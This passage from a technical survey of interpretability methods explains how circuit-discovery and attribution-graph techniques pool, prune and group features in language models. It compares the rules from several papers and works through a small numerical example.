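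They count this as a success because the circuits revealed a distinction that the clusters didn't show. But someone had to notice it by reading the features. A pooled graph doesn't mark two routes as alternatives, and it would look much the same if the model used both on every passage, so a reader could easily mistake the two "to" features for parts of one computation.

Both routes appear in the circuit only if each is common enough in the cluster. The threshold for the "to" circuit was 0.25. If a feature has an effect of 0.6 on the passages where its route applies, and those passages make up half of the cluster, it averages 0.30 and stays. If they make up a third, it averages 0.20 and is removed, along with the evidence of a second route. Some of the thousands of other circuits may therefore look like single mechanisms only because the rarer routes fell below the threshold. Marks and colleagues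 describe evaluating these clusters and circuits as an important open problem.

### Scoring each position separately

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured how much pooling over positions distorts a circuit and proposed a way to avoid the distortion. Its circuits consist of attention heads, MLPs, embeddings and the output, with no SAE features. The arithmetic of pooling is the same for feature circuits, but the paper's numbers can't be applied to them directly.

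They ranked edges in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, using two rules. One adds the absolute scores over all positions and prompts, so nothing can cancel. The other adds the signed scores over the positions in a prompt before taking the absolute value, so scores at different positions can cancel. Among the top 1 percent of edges, the two lists differed by 17.1 percent. When they applied a single rule to different subsets of the data, the lists differed by only 3.9 percent, so sampling noise explains little of the gap. Among the top 10 percent, the figures were 12.1 and 2.3 percent.

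Both rules take absolute values before combining prompts, so the comparison does not measure cancellation between prompts. The 2024 formula also allows this cancellation, so it may lose more than these figures show.

Haklay and colleagues also tested for the opposite error, in which pooling makes an edge look too important. For example, an edge with an effect of 0.03 at each of ten positions has a total of 0.30, higher than that of an edge with an effect of 0.25 at a single position, even though it has little effect at any one position. To see how often this matters, they compared the sum of absolute scores over positions with the largest absolute score at any one position. The top 1 percent of edges under the two measures differed by 17.5 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the control.

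These comparisons show that the choice of rule matters, but not which rule finds the better circuit, since a weak effect that appears at ten positions may well be worth including. To settle the question, Haklay and colleagues built circuits that distinguish token positions and circuits that don't, and tested how well each kind reproduced the model's behaviour.

Their method extends edge attribution patching, a linear estimate like the one in Marks and colleagues. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the upstream component's output by the gradient of the metric at the downstream component's input. This works for components at the same position, but a circuit that distinguishes positions also needs edges between positions, which go through attention in a transformer.

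An attention head computes a query vector at the position it is working on, and compares it with a key vector from that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head takes from that position's value vector. Haklay and colleagues therefore define three kinds of edge, one each for the query, key and value. To score an edge, they:

1. replace one query, key or value vector with its counterpart from the altered prompt;
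2. recompute the head's output, including its attention pattern if a query or key has changed;
3. multiply the change in the head's output by the gradient of the metric at that output.

Because of the second step, a strong key or query edge can show why a head attended to a particular word. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues omit this information.

Distinguishing positions makes the graph much larger. For indirect object identification, Haklay and colleagues report an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small did not distinguish positions and had only about 32,000 edges to test.

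Haklay and colleagues choose the number of edges in the circuit instead of a threshold. Starting with the output at the last position, they repeatedly add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. When they reach that number, they remove any node that has no path back to the input. This avoids leaving an important node in the circuit with no incoming edges, which can happen with a fixed threshold.

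The first test used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any later year is a valid answer. These prompts all have the same number of tokens, and each position always plays the same role. Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find the circuits and 500 others to test them. Circuits that treated positions separately had orders of magnitude fewer edges than those that didn't, and were about as faithful.

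Some of this advantage follows from how the researchers count edges. A circuit that ignores positions must include each of its edges at every position, even if the edge matters at only one. On a 12-token prompt, one useful edge can therefore add 11 useless copies. The position-aware circuit is a smaller part of the computation, since the researchers can ablate those copies without much harm. But a diagram of the other circuit would show the edge only once. The saving in edges therefore overstates how much easier it is to read the position-aware circuit, which may even take more nodes to draw.

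### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Treating token positions separately works only if the positions correspond across prompts. "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted" don't line up after the second word. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", that appear in the same order in every prompt. They call the list of spans a schema. "War" and "Black Plague" then both count as the subject, even though one is longer.

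To score an edge between two spans, they add up the scores of all the token-level edges that run between those spans, and average over prompts:

g(e) = (1/|D|) · Σₓ Σ g_x(e′)

where D is the set of prompts and the inner sum runs over the token-level edges e′ that correspond to e in prompt x. To test the resulting circuit, they translate it back. An edge from "subject" to "start year" becomes every token-level edge between the two spans, and they ablate everything else.

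This method applies the 2024 formula for ordinary text to one span at a time. Effects with opposite signs can no longer cancel across spans, but they still can within a span, so the gain depends on whether the span boundaries separate them. Averaging over prompts still dilutes an edge that matters on only one prompt in ten.

Drawing these boundaries by hand requires knowledge of both the data and the model, so Haklay and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead. Claude receives three groups of five prompts, proposes a schema for each group and merges the three proposals into one. In a second step, it labels the tokens of each prompt. If Claude skips a token, adds a span or changes the order, a program reports the mistake and Claude tries again. The researchers accept a schema only if it can be applied to at least 80 percent of the sampled prompts.

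In one version, Claude also receives a mask marking the tokens that most influence the model under study. A token's influence is the size of its embedding multiplied by the gradient of the metric, and the mask marks tokens whose normalised influence is more than an equal share. Claude is instructed to give a token its own span if the mask marks it on many prompts.

In the task about years, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span when it didn't have the mask. With the mask, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did. This matters because the answer depends on the last two digits. The schema made without the mask gave less faithful circuits at small circuit sizes, although it did better at larger sizes.

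Haklay and colleagues tested the schemas on three tasks:

- **Later years:** The prompts are those about wars and other events, and the model is GPT-2 Small. Llama-3-8B was unsuitable because it splits a four-digit year into a group of three digits and a single digit.
- **Indirect objects:** The prompts are sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the models are GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B.
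- **Gender bias:** The prompts come from Winobias, a benchmark of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions. The model is Llama-3-8B.

They used two measures of faithfulness. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the metric divided by the full model's score. Unlike the measure Marks and colleagues used, it doesn't subtract the score of an empty circuit. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token.

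On all three tasks, circuits with positions reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without them. Schemas that Claude wrote with the mask did about as well as human ones, and sometimes better. Using a schema made a more consistent difference than the choice of schema. For indirect objects in Llama-3-8B, the human schema did not differ significantly from either of Claude's versions over three trials. On Winobias, the human schema generally gave the best agreement with the model's top prediction.

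The automatic labelling was usually accurate, but the reported figures come from the best of three runs. In the best runs, 92 to 100 percent of prompts received a valid division into spans, and people agreed with 81.5 to 100 percent of the labels. In the worst of the other runs, only 48 percent of prompts received a valid division. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o failed to meet the researchers' standard for valid labels. Anyone using the method would have to check the labels before trusting the circuit.

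The Winobias results also show that a small circuit can misrepresent the full model's behavior. One prompt reads "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The correct answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer on about 65 percent of prompts of this type. Haklay and colleagues kept only those prompts, to find the components behind the bias. Yet the smaller circuits often gave the correct answer, and the stereotyped answer became more common as the circuits grew. The effect was stronger when the circuits treated token positions separately. A circuit small enough to read easily could therefore show how the pronoun is resolved correctly, even though the full model gets these prompts wrong.

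It is less clear how well schemas would work on natural text. Every dataset in these tests came from templates: one for the years, 15 for the indirect objects and 33 for Winobias. The spans must also come in the same order every time. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary" need separate schemas and circuits because the two roles switch places. One schema could cover both only by putting the two names in one span, which would mix effects the researchers wanted to separate. Biographies and web passages vary far more, and Haklay and colleagues didn't test the method on them.

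### One node per token type

Some prompts repeat the same few roles many times, which makes a simpler solution possible. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied the method of Marks and colleagues to prompts that teach a task by example, such as

hot → cold
big → small
fast →

The model should infer that the task is to give the opposite, and answer "slow". The researchers studied Gemma-1 2B, an open Google model with 18 layers and about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs for the residual stream and the attention outputs, and transcoders for the MLPs. Their 23 tasks included translating words, changing verb tense, recalling facts about places and people, and picking an item from a short list.

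A separate node for every position would be wasteful here, since the third arrow does much the same job as the seventh. A single node per feature would mix arrows with answers. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore sorted the tokens into six types:

- **Prompt:** the opening instruction, such as "Follow the pattern:".
- **Input:** the last token before each arrow.
- **Arrow:** the arrow itself.
- **Output:** the last token before each line break.
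- **Newline:** the line break.
- **Extra:** everything else, such as the earlier tokens of a long word.

Each node is a pair of a feature and a token type, and it combines the feature's effects over all tokens of that type. The number of nodes therefore doesn't grow with the number of examples in the prompt. Unlike a span in a schema, a token type can occur any number of times. But the graph loses the order of the examples, so it can't show whether information reached an arrow from the preceding answer or from an answer near the start of the prompt.

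The two most important kinds of feature in these circuits each activate mostly on one type of token. Task-detection features activate when a task has just been completed, for instance on "cold" after "hot →". Task-execution features activate just before the answer. Averaged over tasks, 96.8 percent of the detection features' total activation fell on output tokens, and 89.8 percent of the execution features' total activation fell on arrows. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated the detection features and held attention patterns fixed, the corresponding execution features became much less active, as expected. This effect was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

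This concentration suggests that there is little mixing across token types for these features, so a single node per feature might have given nearly the same scores. Separating the types matters more for a feature active in several roles, because its effects on inputs might otherwise cancel its effects on answers. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report how the circuits would change without the types, so the benefit for faithfulness is unknown.

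They made three other changes to the 2024 method:

- **Metric:** The original approach would have measured only the last answer in the prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that features relevant to the task then often had strong negative effects on the other pairs. One explanation they offer is that these prompts are very repetitive, so mechanisms that copy earlier text dominate the last prediction. They used the predictions for every pair except the first.
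- **Ablation:** They set ablated features to zero instead of to an average, on the grounds that SAE features are normally inactive.
- **Layers:** They searched only layers 10 to 17, because the earlier layers mostly process individual tokens and the effect estimates there were less accurate.

The change of metric also pools effects. A prompt with ten pairs now contributes nine predictions, so the effect of a feature that matters for only one of them is diluted within the prompt before any averaging over prompts.

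Circuits of about 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 across the tasks, measured on prompts not used to find them. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated features only in layers 11 and 12, between 10 and 60 nodes were enough for the same score. This test is easier because the model computes everything in the other layers as usual, so the result doesn't mean that 60 nodes explain the behaviour as well as 500 do. The 500-node figure has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since layers 0 to 9 remain intact. That exempts more than half of the model from ablation, whereas Marks and colleagues had exempted only a third of theirs.

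The researchers had to ablate several hundred features to destroy the model's performance, far more than in Pythia-70M, probably because the larger model has more features that can perform the same function. Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw several competing detection and execution features for one task.

Pooling by token type may also have made the effect estimates worse. Because each layer had few nodes with any effect, Kharlapenko and colleagues could ablate every one of them in the input, arrow and output groups and compare the true effects with the estimates. The correlation was fairly low before layer 6, and for attention and MLP features it became adequate only in the last third of the model. They suggest the quality of their SAEs, the difficulty of the tasks and the pooling by token type as possible causes, but did not separate them. Pooling could plausibly contribute because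 ablating a pooled node changes a feature at every arrow at once, and these changes can interact, while the linear estimate adds them. If pooling is responsible, it can put the wrong nodes below the threshold even when no effects cancel.

Token types let researchers match nodes across tasks. An arrow, for example, plays the same role in a translation prompt as in a prompt about opposites, so one can disable the circuit for one task and measure the effect on another. For each task, Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated the nodes with the largest effects until faithfulness on that task fell to 0.3, then measured how far faithfulness fell on each of the other tasks.

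Most of the damage was confined to the original task, except between closely related tasks, such as translation in different directions, or naming the language a person speaks and naming the language spoken in a place. This is good evidence that the circuits don't consist mainly of general components for reading the prompt format, because disabling those would have damaged every task.

However, sparse features make this test easier to pass. A feature for translation into Spanish is probably inactive on a prompt about opposites, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing. The result therefore shows that the strongest nodes for one task are mostly inactive or unimportant on the others, but not that the circuit contains everything the task needs. The researchers ablated only nodes, so they didn't test the edges.

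## Pruning by share of influence on the output (2025)

A fixed cut-off doesn't show how much of the behaviour depends on the discarded nodes. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced a relative rule for pruning attribution graphs. They score each node by its influence on the output along all paths through the graph, then keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80 percent of the total influence. They then prune the edges similarly, with a threshold of 98 percent. Because these thresholds are shares, researchers can use the same numbers for any prompt or model.

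### From edge weights to influence

The calculation has six steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide the weights of the edges into each node by their sum, so that every node's inputs add up to 1.
3. Multiply the weights along each path from a node to an output token to get the path's strength, and add up the strengths of all such paths. The total is the node's influence on that token.
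4. If the graph has several output tokens, weight each one by its probability.
5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, up to 80 percent of the total.
6. Recalculate influence on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its normalised weight times the influence of the node it leads into, and keep the top edges, up to 98 percent of the total.

Take an invented graph with one prompt token (e), three features, one error node and one output token (y). After step 2, the inputs are:

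| Node | Inputs |
|---|---|
| y | f2 0.6, f3 0.3, f1 0.1 |
| f2 | f1 0.8, error 0.2 |
| f3 | f1 0.5, e 0.5 |
| f1 | e 1.0 |

Feature f1 influences y directly (0.1), through f2 (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48) and through f3 (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15), for a total of 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.88 for e, 0.60 for f2, 0.30 for f3 and 0.12 for the error node.

Of the three features, f1 has the weakest direct edge to the output but the most influence on it. Multiplying along paths therefore gives a high score to the kind of upstream cause that Mueller warned a fixed cut-off can miss.

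Real graphs have far too many paths to list, so the method uses a matrix. Let A[t, s] be the normalised weight of the edge from source s to target t. Then A² holds the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because the graph has no loops. Each output token has a row in B that lists every node's influence on it, and the final score of a node s is

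influence(s) = Σ_k p_k · B[k, s]

where p_k is the probability of output token k. By default, the *circuit-tracer* library traces back from the ten most likely tokens or from those that make up 95 percent of the probability, whichever set is smaller. A feature that promotes only the second most likely token therefore gets some influence too. Hanna and colleagues also let users trace from other targets, such as the difference between two tokens' scores.

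With A indexed as above, the last product in the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues is in the wrong direction. It multiplies B by a column of probabilities, B·p, which gives the influence of the output tokens on every other node. That influence is zero because no edges leave an output token, so the next line would divide zero by zero. The correct product is pᵀB, which matches their description in words, a weighted average of the rows of B. *DifFRACT* uses the opposite convention, with sources as rows and targets as columns, and correctly takes each node's influence from the target's column. Its target is a feature instead of an output token, and it merges token positions before calculating influence.

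### Where the 80 percent line falls

The influences in the example add up to 2.63:

| Node | Influence | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| e | 0.88 | 33% |
| f1 | 0.73 | 61% |
| f2 | 0.60 | 84% |
| f3 | 0.30 | 95% |
| error | 0.12 | 100% |

The pseudocode for nodes keeps those whose cumulative share is at most 80 percent. Only e and f1 qualify, so it removes f2, the node that takes the total past 80 percent, even though f2 supplies 60 percent of the output's input. The pseudocode for edges, however, keeps the edge that takes the total past its threshold.

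In *circuit-tracer*, f2 would stay. According to the library's documentation, the node threshold keeps the smallest set of nodes whose cumulative influence reaches the chosen value, as Hanna and colleagues define it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which also uses transcoder circuits, describes the same rule. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the node that crosses the threshold usually has a tiny share of the influence, so whether it is kept hardly matters. It matters more in a small graph or at a low threshold. At a threshold of 30 percent, the pseudocode would keep nothing in this example, because e alone exceeds the limit.

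Output tokens need to be exempt from pruning. Their influence is zero, so they rank last, and following the pseudocode literally would prune them. But the edge step sets their influence to their probability, which makes sense only if they are still in the graph.

The pseudocode ranks prompt tokens and error nodes together with features. The paper on *circuit-tracer* doesn't specify whether the library does too, and the choice can change which features survive. In the example, e accounts for a third of the total influence. If the program always kept tokens and ranked only the other nodes, the total would be 1.75. f1 and f2 would then reach only 76 percent, so f3 would also stay in the graph.

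When the program ranks error nodes with the other nodes, it may prune them and make the graph look better explained than it is. Suppose it keeps only e, f1, f2 and y. Step 6 normalises the inputs again, so f2 appears to get all its input from f1, although 20 percent came from a pruned error node. A pruned graph without error nodes is therefore not evidence that the transcoder reconstructed everything.

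The four remaining edges have scores of 1.00 (e to f1), 0.86 (f1 to f2), 0.86 (f2 to y) and 0.14 (f1 to y). Pruning at 98 percent keeps all four, but pruning at 90 percent would remove the direct edge from f1 to y.

### What a share of influence measures

The inputs of y add up to 1, but the influences add up to 2.63 because the method counts a path once for every node on it before y. For example, the path from e through f1 and f2 to y has a strength of 0.48, so it adds 0.48 to the influence of each of e, f1 and f2, or 1.44 in all. The total of 2.63 is the average number of steps in a path, weighted by strength.

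Keeping 80 percent of the influence therefore doesn't mean keeping 80 percent of the paths. Keeping e, f1 and f2 retains 84 percent of the influence but leaves only two complete paths to the output, with a combined strength of 0.58. Keeping only e and f1 retains 61 percent of the influence and leaves a single path with a strength of 0.10.

Only an ablation test, such as faithfulness, can measure a share of the behaviour, so path strength doesn't measure that either. Ameisen and colleagues say that their threshold corresponds only "very roughly" to the influence lost. Elsewhere they write that the default settings reduce the behaviour explained by only 20 percent, but they support this with a 20 percent drop in the completeness score, which they calculate from the graph without running the pruned circuit.

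Repeated counting also favours long chains of similar features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, gave a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Each is credited with passing on much the same information, so together they can take a large share of the total influence and push other nodes below the pruning threshold. The CLT collapsed this chain into features in layer 1. On a prompt of this kind, paths averaged 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT, so the nodes that make up 80 percent of the influence in one graph are not equivalent to those in the other.

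Taking absolute values removes the difference between support and opposition. If f3 pushed against y in the example, the three routes from f1 would add up to 0.10 + 0.48 − 0.15 = 0.43, but the method would still give f1 an influence of 0.73 and f3 an influence of 0.30. One advantage is that a node's strong positive and negative effects can't cancel out, as they could under the pooling rules of 2024. But two nodes that cancel each other exactly also rank high, even if removing both would change nothing. The graph keeps the original edge weights, so a reader can still look up their signs after pruning.

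Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative that sets negative weights to zero. If f3 opposed y, this version would give it no influence. It would show only which nodes promote the output and would omit inhibition.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and tokens instead of error nodes. The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs:

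completeness score = Σ_t I(t) · (1 − E(t)) / Σ_t I(t)

Here t runs over the nodes that have inputs, I(t) is the influence of node t (or its probability, for an output token), and E(t) is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the total strength of the paths that start at a prompt token. Every path in the full graph starts at a prompt token or an error node, so the replacement score equals the combined influence of the prompt tokens.

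In the example, the nodes with inputs are y, f1, f2 and f3, whose influences add up to 2.63. The error node supplies 20 percent of the input to f2, which has an influence of 0.60, so the error node's contribution is 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. The completeness score is therefore 1 − 0.12/2.63, or 0.95. The replacement score is the influence of e, which is 0.88.

After pruning, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. The scores then show what the reader of the smaller graph can no longer trace:

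| Nodes kept besides y | Share of influence | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| e, f1, f2, f3 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| e, f1, f2 | 84% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| e, f1 | 61% | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Removing the error node lowers neither score because it already counted as an error. Removing f3 lowers the replacement score much more than the completeness score, because the paths through f3 no longer reach back to a token and so contribute nothing to the replacement score. The completeness score still includes the explained inputs of f1 and f2.

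The two scores can also differ sharply on real prompts. For one prompt, a CLT with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders of the same size had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37, probably because their longer paths give errors more places to enter.

Some published scores use the same names for slightly different quantities. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia, a website where people build and annotate attribution graphs, counts a feature as explained only if the user has placed it in a group. A Neuronpedia score therefore depends on how many features the user has grouped, as well as on the transcoder and the threshold.

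Neither score applies to the simplified diagrams in most case studies. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how sufficient those diagrams are, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting. A diagram for an addition problem, for example, may leave out features that detect that the prompt is mathematical.

### How much the default thresholds remove

Ameisen and colleagues showed the effect of the threshold by pruning the graph for one acronym prompt at four settings. The prompt begins "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", and the model completes it with "SG".

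| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first nodes removed contribute little to the completeness score. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces the score by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces the score by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. These four rows give no particular reason to stop at 0.8. A reader willing to examine 137 nodes instead of 55 would recover much of the lost completeness.

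Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. They set them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping graphs small enough for people to interpret, much the same compromise as in the 2024 circuits. The default thresholds typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, although the exact figures depend on prompt length. Most of the reduction in edges probably comes from removing nodes. If edges are spread evenly, removing nine in ten nodes also removes about 99 in 100 edges. The 98 percent edge threshold then accounts for only a further factor of about 5.

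For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also use an adaptive version, which works backwards from the output instead of building the full graph first:

1. Calculate the edges into the output tokens.
2. Estimate every node's influence from the edges found so far, treating nodes whose own inputs are still unknown as errors.
3. Pick the most influential of those nodes and calculate their inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph contains a target number of explored nodes.

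In the small example, the first step finds f2 (0.6), f3 (0.3) and f1 (0.1). Exploring f2 reveals the route from f1 through f2, which raises the estimate for f1 to 0.58 and puts it ahead of f3. If the program then explores f1 and stops, it misses the route from f1 through f3, and its estimate for f1 stays at 0.58 instead of rising to 0.73. Adaptive construction can therefore underestimate an early node that acts through many weak intermediates, and a later pruning step can't correct this, because the program never calculated the missing edges.

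*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used this approach with a limit of 7,500 feature nodes. The package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a version of *circuit-tracer*, has the same limit by default. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku CLT averages 235 active features per token, and at that rate a graph would reach the limit at about 32 tokens. On longer prompts, the limit removes features before the 80 percent rule applies.

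### Tests of the ranking

If the ranking is right, ablating a high-influence feature should change the model's output more than ablating a low-influence one. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in turn and measuring how far the output probabilities moved (the KL divergence). They then compared this change with three possible predictors:

- the feature's activation;
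- the weight of its direct edge to the output;
- its influence through all paths.

Influence predicted the change best, followed by the direct edge and then activation. This result supports doing the extra work of tracing paths rather than ranking features by activation alone.

In a second test, also averaged over 20 prompts, the researchers took pairs of features, ablated the upstream one, and measured the relative change in the downstream one's activation. The Spearman correlation between this change and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. In three graphs that they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no ablation effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

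A correlation of 0.72 is good for a score that takes so little computation, but part of the agreement results from the test's design. Ablating a feature means removing its output over a range of layers while freezing attention patterns and holding the MLP outputs in that range fixed. Under these conditions, a direct edge between two features is almost certain to show the predicted effect, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the informative part of such a test is whether the effects further downstream match the graph.

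Because attention is frozen, the test also can't detect effects that pass through changes in attention, which are missing from the graph too. Influence has no sign, so the test uses the absolute change in activation. As a result, a feature that the graph shows as exciting another could suppress it in the model without lowering the correlation.

The tests support the ranking of features more than the choice of cutoff. Both ablate single features, while pruning at 80 percent removes hundreds or thousands at once. The features below the cutoff could each have a small effect but a large one together, especially if they can compensate for one another. Testing the cutoff would require ablating all of them in the original model and measuring how much of the behaviour remained.

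### Thresholds in later work

Several later papers kept the 80 percent rule for nodes, but others used much higher or lower thresholds. The table omits edge thresholds for papers that apply their cumulative rule only to features.

| Work | Node threshold | Edge threshold | Size after pruning, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.98 | 55 nodes for the acronym prompt |
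| Hanna and colleagues, code example | 0.8 | 0.95 | |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | 0.8 | 0.98 | |
| *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* | 0.95 | | 200–700 features |

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also used thresholds of 80 percent for nodes and 95 percent for edges. Its graphs came from *circuit-tracer*, whose documentation gives a default edge threshold of 98 percent, so papers that use the same library can differ in how many edges they keep.

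A high threshold makes sense when software does the next step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* starts with 600 to 5,000 features per graph and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 95 percent of the features' influence. A program then groups the kept features by how they respond to related prompts. A person would struggle to label hundreds of features, but the program reduces them to a much smaller number of groups.

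Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used lower thresholds even though a language model did the grouping. They studied Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders. At a threshold of 0.7, the denser graphs had about 585 features and cost about 61 cents each to annotate. At 0.4, graphs had roughly 40 to 80 features and cost 3 to 6 cents each. They used 0.7 to compare the automatic groups with human ones, and 0.4 for the larger sets of prompts, including 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Annotating 1,000 graphs costs $30 to $60 at 0.4, compared with about $600 at 0.7.

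The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes. A setting of 0.7 left 27 nodes for the acronym prompt and about 585 features in the denser Gemma graphs. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so we can't isolate a single cause, but longer paths in graphs from per-layer transcoders may contribute. A relative threshold avoids the problem with units that made T_N hard to transfer, but it doesn't guarantee a readable graph. Someone who needs 50 nodes still has to adjust the setting for each model.

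Even 0.4 can be enough to find a particular step. Patel and colleagues tested 100 questions such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model plausibly has to identify Texas before answering "Austin". The pruned graph for the Dallas question had only 42 features. The automatic grouping found the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs, and human review found it in two more. The remaining graph had no feature for it. The missing feature might have fallen below the threshold or never been active.

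Suppressing the groups for the intermediate step lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it, so the step that remained after pruning does affect the output. But the researchers knew in advance which concept to look for, so the result is weaker support for using 0.4 on an unfamiliar behaviour, where nobody would know which step was missing.

Some uses of attribution graphs don't require a readable graph. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each line of code written by a language model and computed statistics from it, such as the number of nodes, the density of connections, and the ratio of influence from error nodes to influence from features. They then trained a set of decision trees on these statistics to predict whether the line was correct. They report that, in Python, C++ and Java, the graph statistics predicted correctness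 more reliably than measures such as the model's confidence.

No person has to label the nodes of such a graph, so the main reasons to prune it are to save computation and remove noise. A researcher could choose the threshold that gives the best predictions on unseen code, which is a clearer criterion than readability. He et al. rank nodes with a single backward pass instead of the matrix B, because they consider matrix inversion impractical for large graphs. Their threshold is therefore on a different scale from the 80 percent rule.

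The threshold also affects the inputs to such a classifier. Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible directed edges. In the small example, pruning to e, f1, f2 and y raises it from 8/30, or 0.27, to 4/12, or 0.33. The influence from error nodes falls to zero because the only error node has been removed. A classifier trained on graphs pruned at one threshold could therefore make poor predictions on graphs pruned at another, even if the model's computation were identical.

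### Causes that no threshold restores

Raising the threshold to 100 percent restores every node and edge in the original attribution graph. Inactive features and the causes of attention patterns are still missing, because the graph never contained them.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the attention problem with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The options are 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C), and Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces the answer to a feature active on tokens after "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They later found three features that appear to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They suspect that the features direct the model's attention to the right answer. The graph has no edges for that route, so it would be missing at any pruning threshold.

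The method doesn't measure how nodes change attention patterns, which can also distort the ranking of nodes in the graph. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" gets a very low score for influence on the output "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it contributes mainly by changing attention patterns. If so, the score understates its influence, and pruning could remove a word that the model relies on.

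Inactive features can matter too. Researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make the model decline to answer, and features for familiar names that suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the features for declining are inactive and so absent from the circuit, even though their inactivity is part of the explanation.

A researcher who suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when the researcher can think of a suitable contrasting prompt. Otherwise, the candidates are the tens of millions of inactive features, and a ranking based on the original graph can't narrow them down.

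## Grouping the surviving features by role (2025–2026)

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often contains several features that play the same role. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but on this prompt only the word's initial D matters. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into a supernode, which they draw as a single box.

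Pruning more features can't replace grouping them. It might leave only one of the three features, which carries only part of the influence of "Digital", so the word would look less important than it is.

Such near-duplicates are common because transcoders often split concepts more finely than a reader needs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but every candidate was active on only some. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so although a larger transcoder leaves smaller errors, its graphs need more grouping.

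### Forming groups and drawing edges between them

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar links to prompt or output tokens, or have similar incoming and outgoing edges. They choose among these criteria based on the claim they want the diagram to support. They generally also want the members of a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. If one member adds 0.3 to a later node and another subtracts 0.3, a single arrow from the group can't represent both effects.

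The features in a supernode don't need to have one clear meaning. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. It is included because of what it contributes on this prompt.

The edge from a source supernode s to a target supernode t is a weighted average over the target's members:

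W(t, s) = Σ_i x(i) · Σ_j A′(i, j) / Σ_i x(i)

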